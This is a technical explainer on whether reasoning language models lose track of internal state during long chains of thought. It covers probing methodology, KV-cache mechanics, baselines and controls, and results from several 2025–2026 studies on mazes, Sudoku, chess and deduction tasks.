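# Whether reasoning models lose track of their internal state during long chains of thought

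## What does it mean for a model's internal state to degrade?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards chains that end in correct answers, or by distillation, which trains a model on chains that a stronger model wrote. As the model writes, it also computes large arrays of numbers that never appear in the text. The model's internal state is the information about the problem that these numbers represent, such as the position on a board, the value of a variable, or the likely answer.

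Researchers read that state with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one chosen fact from the model's internal numbers while the model stays unchanged. A fact is readable if the probe predicts it better than a baseline such as guessing. In some experiments, a fact that was readable at the end of the prompt became less readable as the chain of thought grew, which is called degradation.

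Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a clear case of degradation. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, small text mazes and asked for the next move. A probe could identify the contents of a maze cell with 75% accuracy just before the model began to reason, and with 60% accuracy just after it finished. Whether the model forgot part of the maze depends on where a language model keeps information.

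A small maze in the same format will serve as the example:

```
  0 1 2 3 4
0 # # # # #
1 # _ _ G #
2 # A # _ #
3 # _ _ _ #
4 # # # # #
```

Here # is a wall, _ an open cell, A the agent and G the goal. The agent starts at row 2, column 1, and the goal is at row 1, column 3. The correct next move is up, because going up and then right twice reaches the goal in three moves, while the route around the bottom takes five.

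### Hidden states and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Arghal and colleagues wrote their mazes so that every cell takes exactly one token, so the G above has its own position in the sequence. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at a given token position and layer is a hidden state. In GPT-OSS-20B, each hidden state has 2,880 numbers.

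Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that take a sequence of tokens and predict the next one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the same vector after attention has added its output. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out.

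Attention works through three further vectors, which each attention head computes from the hidden state at every position. The key indicates what kind of information a position has to offer, the value is the information itself, and the query represents what the current position needs. The head compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at all positions up to and including $t$, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one:

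$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. It then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the current hidden state. When the model is about to write the goal's column, for instance, a query might match the key at the G token, and the value there would bring over the goal's location.

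Information therefore has two routes, up through the layers at one position and across from earlier positions to later ones, which *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares to highways. On the second route, a head in layer 3 can use only what earlier positions had computed at the same depth, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), so the early layers at one token cannot use a result that emerged in a late layer at the previous token.

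### From prompt to answer

The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores the keys and values of every prompt token at every layer in the KV cache. Then it generates one token at a time. At each step it processes only the newest token, appends that token's keys and values to the cache, and computes attention over everything stored there. The token it produces becomes the next input.

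A chain of thought about the maze might read: "From (2,1), up leads to (1,1), which is open. Right leads to (1,2), also open." Once the model has written this, it can attend to "(1,2)" in the text instead of having to carry the agent's imagined position forward in its current hidden state. Text that a model uses in this way is external memory. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes "iteration heads", which are attention heads that retrieve earlier results from the model's own text. In a counting task, such a head attends to "Step 4" when the model produces "Step 5".

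### The prompt's vectors never change

In a standard decoder-only transformer, the vectors at prompt positions stay exactly as they were, however much the model writes afterwards.

This is because the vector that enters the first layer depends only on the token and its position, and attention in every layer gives each position information only from itself and earlier positions. The hidden state at the G token therefore depends, at every layer, only on the prompt up to and including G, and no later token can change it. In a decoder-only model, the cache is "write-once per token and read-forever" (*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, 2026). In models with bidirectional attention, by contrast, each new token would change the keys and values at all positions, as *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) notes.

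So after five thousand tokens of reasoning, the stored keys and values at the G token are unchanged. A probe that finds the goal from the hidden state at G will work equally well at any later time, since its input is the same. If something degrades, it is either the information at the current position, which the model computes afresh for each token, or the model's use of the information stored at G.

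Experiments on degradation mostly measure the internal state at the current position. *Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the latest token's hidden state at the final layer as a proxy for the model's whole internal state. This is a natural choice because the model picks its next token from that vector, but a probe on it can miss most of what the model passes to later steps. Later positions never attend to the final layer's output, because that layer's keys and values are computed from the vectors that enter it. Information reaches later steps only through the key-value cache or the choice of token.

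### Four meanings of "losing the state"

Suppose the model is 3,000 tokens into its reasoning about the maze, and a probe on the current hidden state fails to decode the goal's location.

The goal's location may be absent from that vector. If the model is checking whether (3,2) is open, the next few words do not depend on the goal, and perhaps no attention head has copied its location there. In that case every probe would fail, whatever its layer or design. That is hard to establish, because one probe's failure is only weak evidence that others would fail. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came fairly close in a related puzzle, in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They described seven boxes and their contents, then some changes ("Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1"), and had ordinary language models complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the" without any chain of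 thought. At the last token of the prompt in CodeLlama-13B, linear probes for the location of each object mentioned in the text had accuracy below 0.3, with chance at about 0.12. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 0.9, with chance at about 0.5. The vector held the information needed to complete the sentence and little about the other boxes.

Yet the model still had information about the other boxes. If the final sentence had named Box 4, every vector before that point would have been the same, and the model would have had to gather the contents of Box 4 from them. This is a second kind of loss, in which information is missing from one position but available at others. In the maze, the goal's location would still be available at the G token and wherever the chain of thought mentions "(1,3)". A probe that can draw on many positions would find it even when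 a probe on one position fails. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports this pattern for the final answer to multiple-choice questions. Linear probes on single positions in the chains of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS did no better than chance, or barely better, but probes that pooled information across the sequence could predict the answer. Arghal and colleagues also have some evidence from intervention. When they replaced the vectors at the maze's own tokens with vectors from an altered maze, in all layers at once, the model's move changed.

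The current vector may also hold the goal's location in a different form. At the end of the prompt it might encode "row 1, column 3", and in the middle of the chain "one up and two right of the agent". Anyone who knows the agent's cell can convert one into the other, but a probe trained on the first form would fail on the second. This is re-encoding, a change in how or where the model stores information, and it can make a probe fail even when no information is lost. The type of probe matters too. On 11×11 mazes, before any reasoning, Arghal and colleagues got 39.1% accuracy from a linear probe and 75.7% from a small two-layer network on the same hidden states. With only the linear probe, they would have concluded that the model had a very poor map. But if the vector now holds only the plan "up, right, right", the change is more than re-encoding. Many different mazes have that plan as their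 solution, so part of the map is missing from the vector.

Finally, the information can be present in the current vector but go unused. The probe locates the goal correctly, but the model still answers "down". *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, a 2024 paper, called this kind of failure "know but don't tell". *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) measured it with a simpler task. A prompt assigns values to two keys, adds filler text and asks for the first value. On trials where the small model Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong value, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

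When a probe reads the correct move from the hidden state but the model answers wrongly, this shows that the information was present, but not where the process failed. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example that also applies to the maze. Suppose a model chooses between two moves by comparing scores. It always scores "down" at 0, and it scores "up" at −1 when up is correct and −2 when it is not, so it always answers "down". On each error, a probe can read the correct move from the hidden state, but anyone could also read it from the scores. The model kept the information as far as the scores, and it erred because "down" still scored higher.

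A vector can also affect a model's prediction even when probes recover little from it. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found positions in the final layer where the count was easy to read but had no effect on the prediction. At positions in the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, but swapping the vectors flipped the prediction. Low readability is therefore weak evidence that a vector has stopped affecting the prediction.

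### Three kinds of state

The maze in the prompt is a static state. Its walls and goal don't move, so the correct label for a probe is the same at every generation position (each place in the chain of thought).

The agent's imagined position is a changing state. As the model works through the moves up, right, right, the position goes from (2,1) to (1,1), (1,2) and (1,3), and state tracking means keeping it correct after each move. If a researcher keeps scoring the probe against the starting cell, accuracy will fall precisely when the model tracks the moves well, so the choice of label can make good tracking look like degradation. Tests of behaviour can make poor tracking look good, because a system that ignores every update still answers correctly whenever the updates don't affect the item in question. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore includes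 a baseline that answers from the initial state only.

The answer, "up", is the third kind. It may become readable only after the model has worked through the routes, or it may be readable from the start if the maze is easy enough.

These three can change in different directions over the same chain of thought. In Arghal and colleagues' experiment, the map became harder to read after reasoning, while a probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Plans of five or more moves were also more readable before the reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split in arithmetic. Probes read the carried digits less accurately within the chain of thought than at the prompt or the answer, whereas the model's preference for the correct answer usually became stable only near the end of the chain.

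Published experiments probe different kinds of internal state, and a single paper sometimes covers several. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) probes for a changing state in one task, the depth of open brackets at each step, and for an answer in another, the final truth value. Zhang and colleagues probe only for the answer. On an easy deduction task, their probe's accuracy tended to fall as the chain went on, but this could happen even if every premise of the problem were still readable from the model's internal state.

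## How is an internal state tracked through a chain of thought?

Researchers test whether an internal state fades by training probes on hidden states from many problems and plotting the probes' accuracy against generation position. A choice at each step can produce or hide a falling curve without any change in the model.

### Choosing what to read, and where

The researcher first picks a fact and obtains its true value for every problem. For facts about the maze itself, the program that draws the maze supplies the value. For a state that changes, such as the agent's imagined position, a simulator has to compute the value by replaying the moves the chain describes.

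A probe for the model's answer can be scored against either the correct answer or the one the model eventually gives. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained a probe on the answers that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B gave to multiple-choice questions. On the 102 test questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer about 80% of the time and the correct answer about 12% of the time, so a researcher who scored it against the correct answers to these questions would think it had nearly failed.

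Probe results also depend on how the researcher divides a problem into facts. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a small transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. Linear probes for the digit in each cell peaked at about 80% accuracy, while probes for whether a digit already appears in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. With the cell probes alone, the model would have seemed to represent only part of the board.

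Researchers also have to choose which layers and token positions to examine. Arghal and colleagues took hidden states from layers 7, 15 and 23, at three formatting tokens just before the reasoning and three just after it. These tokens are the same for every maze, unlike those in the middle of a chain, so differences in the hidden states between mazes cannot come from the current token. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, trained a probe on every layer at the end of the prompt and then followed only the best layer through the chain. This saves work, but if the information later moved to a different layer, it would seem to have been lost.

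To collect the hidden states, a researcher can let the model write its chain and then run the prompt and chain back through the model in a single pass. Later tokens never change earlier hidden states, so this gives the same states as the original generation, apart from rounding errors. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), replaying 180 trials this way changed the accuracy of already trained probes by at most 2.22 percentage points.

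### Training and testing the probe

For a hidden state $h$ and a fact with $C$ possible values, a linear probe computes a probability for each value $z$:

$$p(z \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)_z = \frac{\exp(w_z \cdot h + b_z)}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} \exp(w_c \cdot h + b_c)}$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of weights, $w_c$, for each possible value, and $b$ holds one offset for each. If a maze cell can be a wall, open, the agent or the goal, a probe on GPT-OSS-20B has 4 × 2,880 = 11,520 weights and four offsets. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, to minimise the cross-entropy loss over $N$ examples:

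$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(z_i \mid h_i)$$

The loss is low when the probe assigns high probability to the true values $z_i$. A probe that assigns equal probability to all $C$ possible values has a loss of $\log C$, so a training loss that stays near $\log C$ means the probe has learned almost nothing.

A whole board takes many such predictions. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained small transformers on chess moves and used a separate probe for each of the 64 squares. Each probe had 13 classes, one for "empty" and one for each of the six piece types in each color. Arghal and colleagues instead used one probe for all cells and appended the cell's coordinates to the hidden state. This handicaps a linear probe, because the hidden state then shifts the score for "goal" by the same amount at every cell. The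 poor result of their linear probe is therefore weak evidence about how the model stores the map.

Probes must be tested on problems that were not in their training data, so researchers put all tokens from one maze in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a probe could succeed by recognising the maze, because neighbouring tokens in one chain have similar hidden states and, for a static fact such as the goal's location, the same label. Han and colleagues showed how much a probe can memorise by training probes of increasing size to read the answer to a synthetic puzzle from hidden states computed before any reasoning. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 30% for the smallest probe to 96% for the largest. On unseen problems, it stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, close to the 17.6% expected from guessing.

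### One probe throughout, or a fresh one at each position

A probe trained at position $s$ and tested at position $t$ has accuracy $A(s,t)$, where position 0 is the end of the prompt. A same-probe curve plots $A(0,t)$, and a fresh-probe curve plots $A(t,t)$.

The comparison comes from neuroscience, where researchers decode what a person is seeing or saying from brain recordings. In a method called temporal generalization, they train a classifier on recordings from one moment and test it on recordings from others. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial, interprets accurate decoding at another moment as a sign that the brain's activity has a similar structure at both. *From Thought to Action* (2025) uses the method to distinguish a stable code from a dynamic one, in which the representation of a feature changes over time.

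When $A(0,t)$ falls, the original probe no longer fits the hidden states. The information may have gone or changed form, or the probe's cut-off between "yes" and "no" may be wrong for the later states. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained row, column and box probes at the end of the Sudoku clues and applied them unchanged as the transformer filled in the grid. Exact-match accuracy, which requires a whole set of yes-or-no predictions to be right, fell towards zero. But in the middle layers the probes' AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, stayed at 1.0. Accuracy fell even though the model had not lost track of the board, because the probes had learned their cut-off on sparse grids and it was wrong for full ones, where nearly every digit is present in nearly every row.

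Probes can also fail to transfer between very similar settings. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained probes at an added token that prompts a true-or-false evaluation, then tested them on text without that token. One probe still worked well on Gemma-2-2b, but transfer performance was near chance on Llama-3.2-3b.

A fall in $A(t,t)$ is stronger evidence that the information has been lost. The probe was trained at position $t$, so the fall can't be explained by a change to a new encoding that the same kind of probe could learn. The information may still be at other positions, or in a form that this kind of probe cannot read. If $A(0,t)$ falls while $A(t,t)$ holds steady, the information is still there, but its encoding has changed and the original probe reads it less accurately.

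Fresh probes are informative only if they train successfully, and some of those trained by Han and colleagues did not. On their synthetic puzzle with Qwen3-8B, probes for the next candidate the model would mention finished training with losses between 1.80 and 1.91, while uniform guessing gives a loss of about 1.79. They reported no accuracies for these probes and did not treat the failure as evidence that the information was missing. A fresh probe that does worse than the original probe at the same position is a warning sign of failed training, since training could in principle have found the original's weights.

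Published experiments differ in design, which makes their curves hard to compare. Arghal and colleagues write that their map experiments use probes trained on activations from before the reasoning unless stated otherwise, and they don't mention retraining them to measure the drop in accuracy afterwards. The drop therefore appears to come from using the same probe before and after reasoning, and could be explained by the model encoding the state differently rather than losing it. Zhang and colleagues appear to have trained new probes for each portion of the chain. The experiments in *Reasoning Theater* fall between these two designs. They used one probe per layer, trained on random prefixes of the chain and applied at every position. Such a probe has been trained on late positions too, but it has to use the same weights at every position.

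Afzal and colleagues used fresh probes to predict whether a chain would end in a correct answer. They studied two ordinary instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three sets of mathematics problems. For each model and set, they trained on 10,000 chains and tested on 1,000, half of them correct, so guessing scores 50%. On olympiad problems, the probe for Llama was 76.4% accurate before the model had written anything and 75.9% accurate at the end. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, accuracy fell from 60% to 51.5% over the first tenth of the chain and then climbed to 69.4%, so comparing only the first two points would have suggested degradation.

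They also compared the hidden states without a classifier, using SVCCA, which measures how strongly two sets of vectors correlate along their main directions. Early states resembled the final ones less on AQuA than on the other two datasets, which fits the larger change in the probe's accuracy on AQuA.

### Tokens, steps and fractions

Counting position in tokens shows how much text separates the probe from the prompt. Counting in steps follows the reasoning more closely, but where one step ends and the next begins is a matter of convention. *Reasoning Theater* splits chains at blank lines, while Zhang and colleagues split them at every line break. Afzal and colleagues measured position as a fraction of the chain because steps vary widely in length and style.

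Measuring position as a fraction of the chain makes it easy to average chains of different lengths, but the halfway point may be token 100 in one chain and token 5,000 in another. A length limit can also distort the final measurement. Afzal and colleagues stopped every chain at 512 tokens, so in a chain that reached the limit, "100%" marks the cut-off rather than the conclusion.

With tokens or steps, chains drop out of the average as they end. Take an invented set of 100 chains. In the 60 short ones, the probe is right 95% of the time at every position, and in the 40 long ones it is right 70% of the time at every position. While all the chains are running, average accuracy is

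$$0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 70\% = 85\%.$$

Once the short chains have ended, the average is 70%. The curve has dropped by 15 points although no chain changed.

This could easily happen with real models, which often write longer chains on problems that are hard for them. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) found that shorter chains were more often correct. A researcher can remove the bias by following only the chains that reach the last position on the plot, or by drawing separate curves for short and long chains. Smoothing the average curve does not help, because the mix of chains still changes. Chains that never finish create a similar problem. Han and colleagues ran a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model on 1,000 questions, but could analyse only the 670 chains that produced a final answer within 4,096 tokens.

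Researchers can also measure position relative to an event in the text. Han and colleagues measured position both ways on the same synthetic puzzles. Qwen3.5-4B, with its reasoning mode off, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of several candidates. With position measured as a fraction of the chain, a probe identified the final answer with 17.8% accuracy at the prompt, 18.1% halfway through and 56.9% just before the answer line. With position measured from the answer's first mention in the conclusion, the probe's accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before, 85.7% one token before and 38.9% two tokens after.

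That narrow peak suggests that the probe was reading the word the model was about to write. At the token just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe for the upcoming name was 96.6% accurate, while a probe for the final answer reached 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. An answer curve can therefore rise and fall with the wording of the chain. This does not explain every answer probe. On general-knowledge questions with Qwen3-8B, a probe for the final answer scored 63 points above the baseline, while a probe for the next option the model would mention scored 23 points above it. The two experiments used different models, tasks, probes and positions, so the reason for the reversal is unknown.

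### Baselines and controls

An accuracy figure means little without the score that a probe could get by guessing. In an invented example, a grid has 64 cells and 44 of them are empty. Guessing "empty" every time scores 44/64 = 68.75%. Baseline-corrected readability sets this guess to 0 and a perfect probe to 1:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If the probe's accuracy falls from 95% to 78%, readability falls from 0.84 to 0.30, which means the probe has lost almost two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

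The baseline can also change during a problem. A chess game starts with 32 empty squares, and when ten pieces remain there are 54. If a probe's accuracy stayed at 90%, its readability would fall from 0.80 to 0.36. Balogh and Jelasity found that their chess probes got worse at identifying pieces late in the game, while overall accuracy stayed high because most squares were empty. They therefore also scored the probes only on squares that held a piece or that the probe labelled as holding one. For one model, average accuracy was 84% on all squares and 60% on this measure.

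Arghal and colleagues dealt with the same imbalance by repeating examples of the rarer cell types until every type was equally common in training. Their probe found 83–99% of the goals, but it also labelled neighbouring cells as goals. The repetition may have contributed to this, since a probe trained on more examples of goals tends to label more cells as goals.

A probe can also score well by picking up traces of the input words rather than anything the model has learned. To check for this, researchers can train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights, whose hidden states still carry those traces. Zhang and colleagues found that this probe usually did little better than guessing. On their hardest true-or-false logic puzzles, for instance, it scored 52.2%, compared with 60.3% for the probe on the trained model and 50% for guessing. On an easier deduction task with four choices,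 though, it scored 55–57%, where guessing gives 25%. The probe on the trained model scored 100% on that task, but a probe could get more than half the questions right without using anything the model had learned.

A probe may only be picking up words in the chain, such as a statement that the goal is at (1,3). To check for this, Afzal and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to predict a chain's success from the text alone. On Llama's olympiad problems, BERT reached 69.1% before the chain began, compared with the probe's 76.4%. On Mistral's AQuA chains, however, BERT beat the probe at every point from 60% to 90% of the chain. In its wrong solutions, Mistral often wrote that the question itself might be faulty, which BERT may have picked up. The experiments in *Reasoning Theater* made the test harder by using a stronger reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions to name an answer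 only if the partial chain already indicated one.

Shuffling a probe's labels can show that its assumed baseline accuracy is wrong. Han and colleagues trained a probe to predict which option a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model would mention next. With shuffled labels, they expected 33% accuracy but got 42.6%, because the model tended to discuss options in order, which made some more likely to come next than others. They did not count the result as evidence.

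When a probe finds nothing, researchers also need to check that it could have detected a signal. In the puzzle experiment, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's vector to the hidden states and retrained the probe for the final answer. Its accuracy was 97.5% with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, 24.9% at a thirtieth, and 22.1% without the vector. Any natural signal in that direction was therefore very weak, but the model could still represent the answer in another direction.

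### Forcing an early answer

Researchers can also stop the model partway through its chain and make it answer at once. Ballon and colleagues did this with three Qwen3 models and two GPT-OSS models. They cut each chain at every tenth of its length, added text that ends the reasoning, and let the model produce exactly one token. They then recorded the probability of each answer letter $y$,

$$p_d(y) = p\big(y \mid x, r^{(d)}\big),$$

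where $x$ is the question and $r^{(d)}$ is the first $d$ percent of the chain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy ranged from 30.8% to 42.3% across models with no reasoning, and from 49.0% to 73.1% with the full chain. Still, 7–11% of questions went from a correct answer to a wrong one.

To find out what caused the gains, they replaced the chains with other text of the same length. On their two benchmarks, the original chains raised accuracy by 18.1 to 33.1 points. Random tokens changed it by −3.9 to +4.2 points, and chains from other questions changed it by −18.4 to +3.0 points. The original tokens in shuffled order raised it by 0.3 to 10.8 points. Most of the benefit therefore depended on coherent reasoning about the question. Zhang and colleagues made similar substitutions, including strings of dots, in experiments with probes.

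When a model is interrupted and forced to answer, it can use the whole key-value cache, while most probes read a single vector. If a probe fails but the forced answer is right, the model still has access to the information it needs. However, it may have worked out the answer while responding rather than before the interruption.

Wrong forced answers are also ambiguous. Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped sharply between 90% and 100% of the chain, but Ballon and colleagues traced the drop to formatting rather than a late loss of the answer. In 27% of its chains, the model used a LaTeX command that draws a box around an answer, which biased the forced answer towards "A". Afzal and colleagues found that interruption itself can change the answer. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to stop and reply in two or three words on olympiad problems, only 57 of 100 replies matched the model's normal final answer, even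 with 99% of the chain already written.

Letting a model keep reasoning can also produce a correct answer where forcing it to reply immediately would not. Ballon and colleagues took partial chains that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to another, usually stronger model. With the first fifth of a chain on GPQA Diamond, the second model was right in 20.8–34.1% of cases when it had to answer immediately and in 42.9–68.1% when it could reason further first. With four fifths of the chain, those ranges fell to 16.4–24.6% and 25.5–50.3%. The longer chains may have misled the second model more, but the questions that the first model still got wrong after four fifths of its chain were probably also harder.

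In these experiments, the model was asked only for the final answer. A researcher could interrupt it in the same way and ask what is in a particular maze cell, to test whether the model can still recover the map when a probe cannot.

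## Does the correct answer become harder to read as reasoning goes on?

On hard problems, the correct answer usually becomes easier to read from a model's hidden states as the chain of thought grows. But on a deduction task where a probe can read the answer almost perfectly before any reasoning, the answer becomes harder to read, especially in strong reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues found both patterns in a study of seven related models on four tasks.

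All seven models are based on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters. Two had only pre-training, which for one of them included extra mathematical text. Two more had ordinary instruction tuning. The other three were trained to reason. R1-Distill and OpenR1 were trained on chains of thought written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and SimpleRL was trained with reinforcement learning.

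The deduction task, MuseD, gives a list of premises and asks how two terms are related. One problem states that no Q is N, some Gamma is W, every S is Q, every W is Rho, and every Rho is S. To relate W to N, the model has to link four of these premises, going from W through Rho, S and Q to N, and conclude that no W is N. The premise about Gamma is irrelevant. Problems need 3 to 25 deductive steps, and the hardest of the three levels shuffles the premises and adds irrelevant ones.

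Zebra puzzles give clues such as "Bob is directly left of Carol" and ask who lives in a certain house. MATH is a set of competition problems, and HaluEval contains factual questions that need recall more than reasoning. Each task had a true-or-false version and a multiple-choice version. In HaluEval's original data, the false answers were long sentences and the true ones only a few words, so a probe could have succeeded on length alone. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the false answers.

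### A probe that includes the question

An ordinary linear probe predicts one fixed fact, but the question in every MuseD problem is about a different pair of terms. V-probing, a method from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), solves this by inserting the two terms, such as "W" and "N", between new marker tokens after the premises. The probe then reads the final-layer hidden state at the last marker. Training adjusts only a linear classifier, the vectors for the new markers, and a small update to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors.

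To follow the answer through a chain, Zhang and colleagues placed part of the chain between the problem and the markers. The probe therefore reads a hidden state that the model computes after seeing the question, with attention to the whole prompt and the partial chain, rather than the state the model had while it was writing. That makes V-probing similar to forcing an early answer, except that a trained classifier gives the answer instead of the model.

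The premises remain available at every generation position, so the model could in principle still work out the answer from the prompt alone, as it did before reasoning. If the answer becomes harder to read, either the added text is interfering with that computation or the probe has not learned to read the result.

The extra trainable parts also give the probe some ability of its own. Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on what it could achieve alone. If the true-or-false labels are random and the probe can store at most $P$ bits, its expected accuracy on $N$ training examples is at most

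$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2} \cdot \frac{P}{N}}$$

With the 20,000 training examples used for MuseD, this limit is below 100% only if the probe can store fewer than about 14,400 bits. The paper gives no estimate of $P$, so the proof offers little reassurance. The comparison with a randomly initialised model is better evidence that most of the probe's accuracy comes from what the model has learned.

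### Three patterns

Before any reasoning, the probe on the base model was already more accurate than guessing on every task. Further training raised this starting accuracy only slightly, usually by less than 5 percentage points, while the accuracy of the models' written answers rose much more. On the hardest true-or-false Zebra puzzles, the largest gain over the base model was 2 points for the probe and 30 points for written answers. The reasoning models' success therefore doesn't come mainly from understanding the problem better before they start reasoning. Some of the gain in written answers may not come from reasoning either, because the gain was 32 points on multiple-choice HaluEval, which needs little reasoning. Better compliance with the required answer format could explain part of that gain.

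Zhang and colleagues then probed after increasingly long portions of the chains, using at most the first 5,120 tokens of context. They tested each accuracy curve for a trend by fitting a straight line and computing a rank correlation. The table gives the starting accuracy on the true-or-false versions, where guessing scores 50%, and the direction in which accuracy moved in R1-Distill and OpenR1. Where there were several difficulty levels, it shows the hardest.

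| Task | Base model's probe before reasoning | Strong reasoning models during the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles | 60.3% | Rises |
| MATH | 64.9% | Rises |
| HaluEval | 60.0% | Stays about flat |
| MuseD | 92.4% | Falls |

Models without reasoning training also improved on the hard tasks, but by less. On the easiest multiple-choice Zebra puzzles, the curve for the instruction-tuned model fluctuated without a clear trend. On MuseD, most models declined, with the largest declines in the strong reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on three tasks with Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, along with trained variants of each, and found the same trends.

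Two-dimensional plots of R1-Distill's hidden states are consistent with the probe results. On MuseD, problems with different answers formed clearly separate groups before the chain of thought and overlapped more after it. On Zebra puzzles and MATH, the groups overlapped at first and separated later. The paper plots accuracy by position and reports trend tests but has no table of the values, so the direction of the MuseD result is better documented than its size.

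### What could lower the MuseD curve

The MuseD curve could not rise much because it started high, but that does not explain a steady decline. The base model's probe was at 100% on the two easier levels, and on the hardest level it was at 92.4% for true-or-false questions and 89.1% for multiple choice.

The way the probes were trained might explain why the correct answer seems harder to read later in the chain. Zhang and colleagues trained the probes for the measurements before reasoning for ten passes through the data, or thirty for the smaller datasets. They then set the number of passes for the measurements during the chain according to how quickly the earlier probes had converged. If the MuseD probes learned quickly on short prompts, the later ones may have had fewer passes, even though their inputs were thousands of tokens longer. The paper doesn't give the number of passes for each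 task, so a reader can't rule out that some of the later probes were undertrained.

The limit of 5,120 tokens is another problem. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens, so in long chains the last probe came before the conclusion. This affects reasoning models most, because they write the longest chains. If the answer became readable again near the end of a long MuseD chain, the probes would not have detected it.

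Zhang and colleagues do not report separate curves for the problems that the models went on to solve. The average could fall because the correct answer becomes harder to read even in successful chains, or because some chains move toward a wrong answer and the probe's prediction shifts with them. Another of their results suggests that failed chains contribute. They tested how well the probe's probability for the correct label predicted whether the model's written answer was right. For R1-Distill on the hardest true-or-false MuseD problems, the AUC was 0.53 before the chain and 0.88 after it. The later probe's failures are therefore concentrated on problems that the model also got wrong. The answer may still become somewhat harder to read on solved problems, but the average curve can't show how much.

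These probes also target only the final relation between two terms, so the MuseD result is not evidence about whether a model retains a map of the problem, such as a maze or a grid, throughout its reasoning.

### Giving one model another model's chain

To find out what makes the curves rise or fall, Zhang and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned model chains from the base model, from itself, and from R1-Distill, then probed it again. They used three tasks: true-or-false MuseD at the hardest level, where the model's own curve fell; multiple-choice Zebra puzzles at the easiest level, where it fluctuated; and multiple-choice MATH, where it rose.

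When the instruction-tuned model read a chain written by another model, its curve was closer to that model's curve than to its own usual one. The base model also reached higher probe accuracy when it read chains from DeepSeek-R1. If the MuseD decline depends on the text in the same way, it comes mostly from what strong reasoning models write, rather than from a poorer ability to represent the answer.

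The answer did not become more readable when Zhang and colleagues replaced the chain with a string of dots of the same length, an equally long chain about an unrelated decryption problem, or up to five repetitions of the prompt. The benefit on hard tasks therefore does not come simply from having more tokens to compute with. In the preprint, they conclude that the meaning of the text is the "dominant driver" of the change. Their published abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning uses the milder phrase "key driver".

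The milder wording fits the evidence better, because none of these substitutes kept the chain's words while destroying its argument. Wang and Wei (2026) tested that change in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, using models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. One model wrote a chain, and then the same model or another read it and answered the question. In one pairing, tested on 1,500 questions, accuracy was 49.9% without a chain and 84.2% with it. Accuracy was 83.5% when the chain's sentences were shuffled, 78.3% when its words were shuffled in intact blocks of three, and 69.6% when all its words were in random order.

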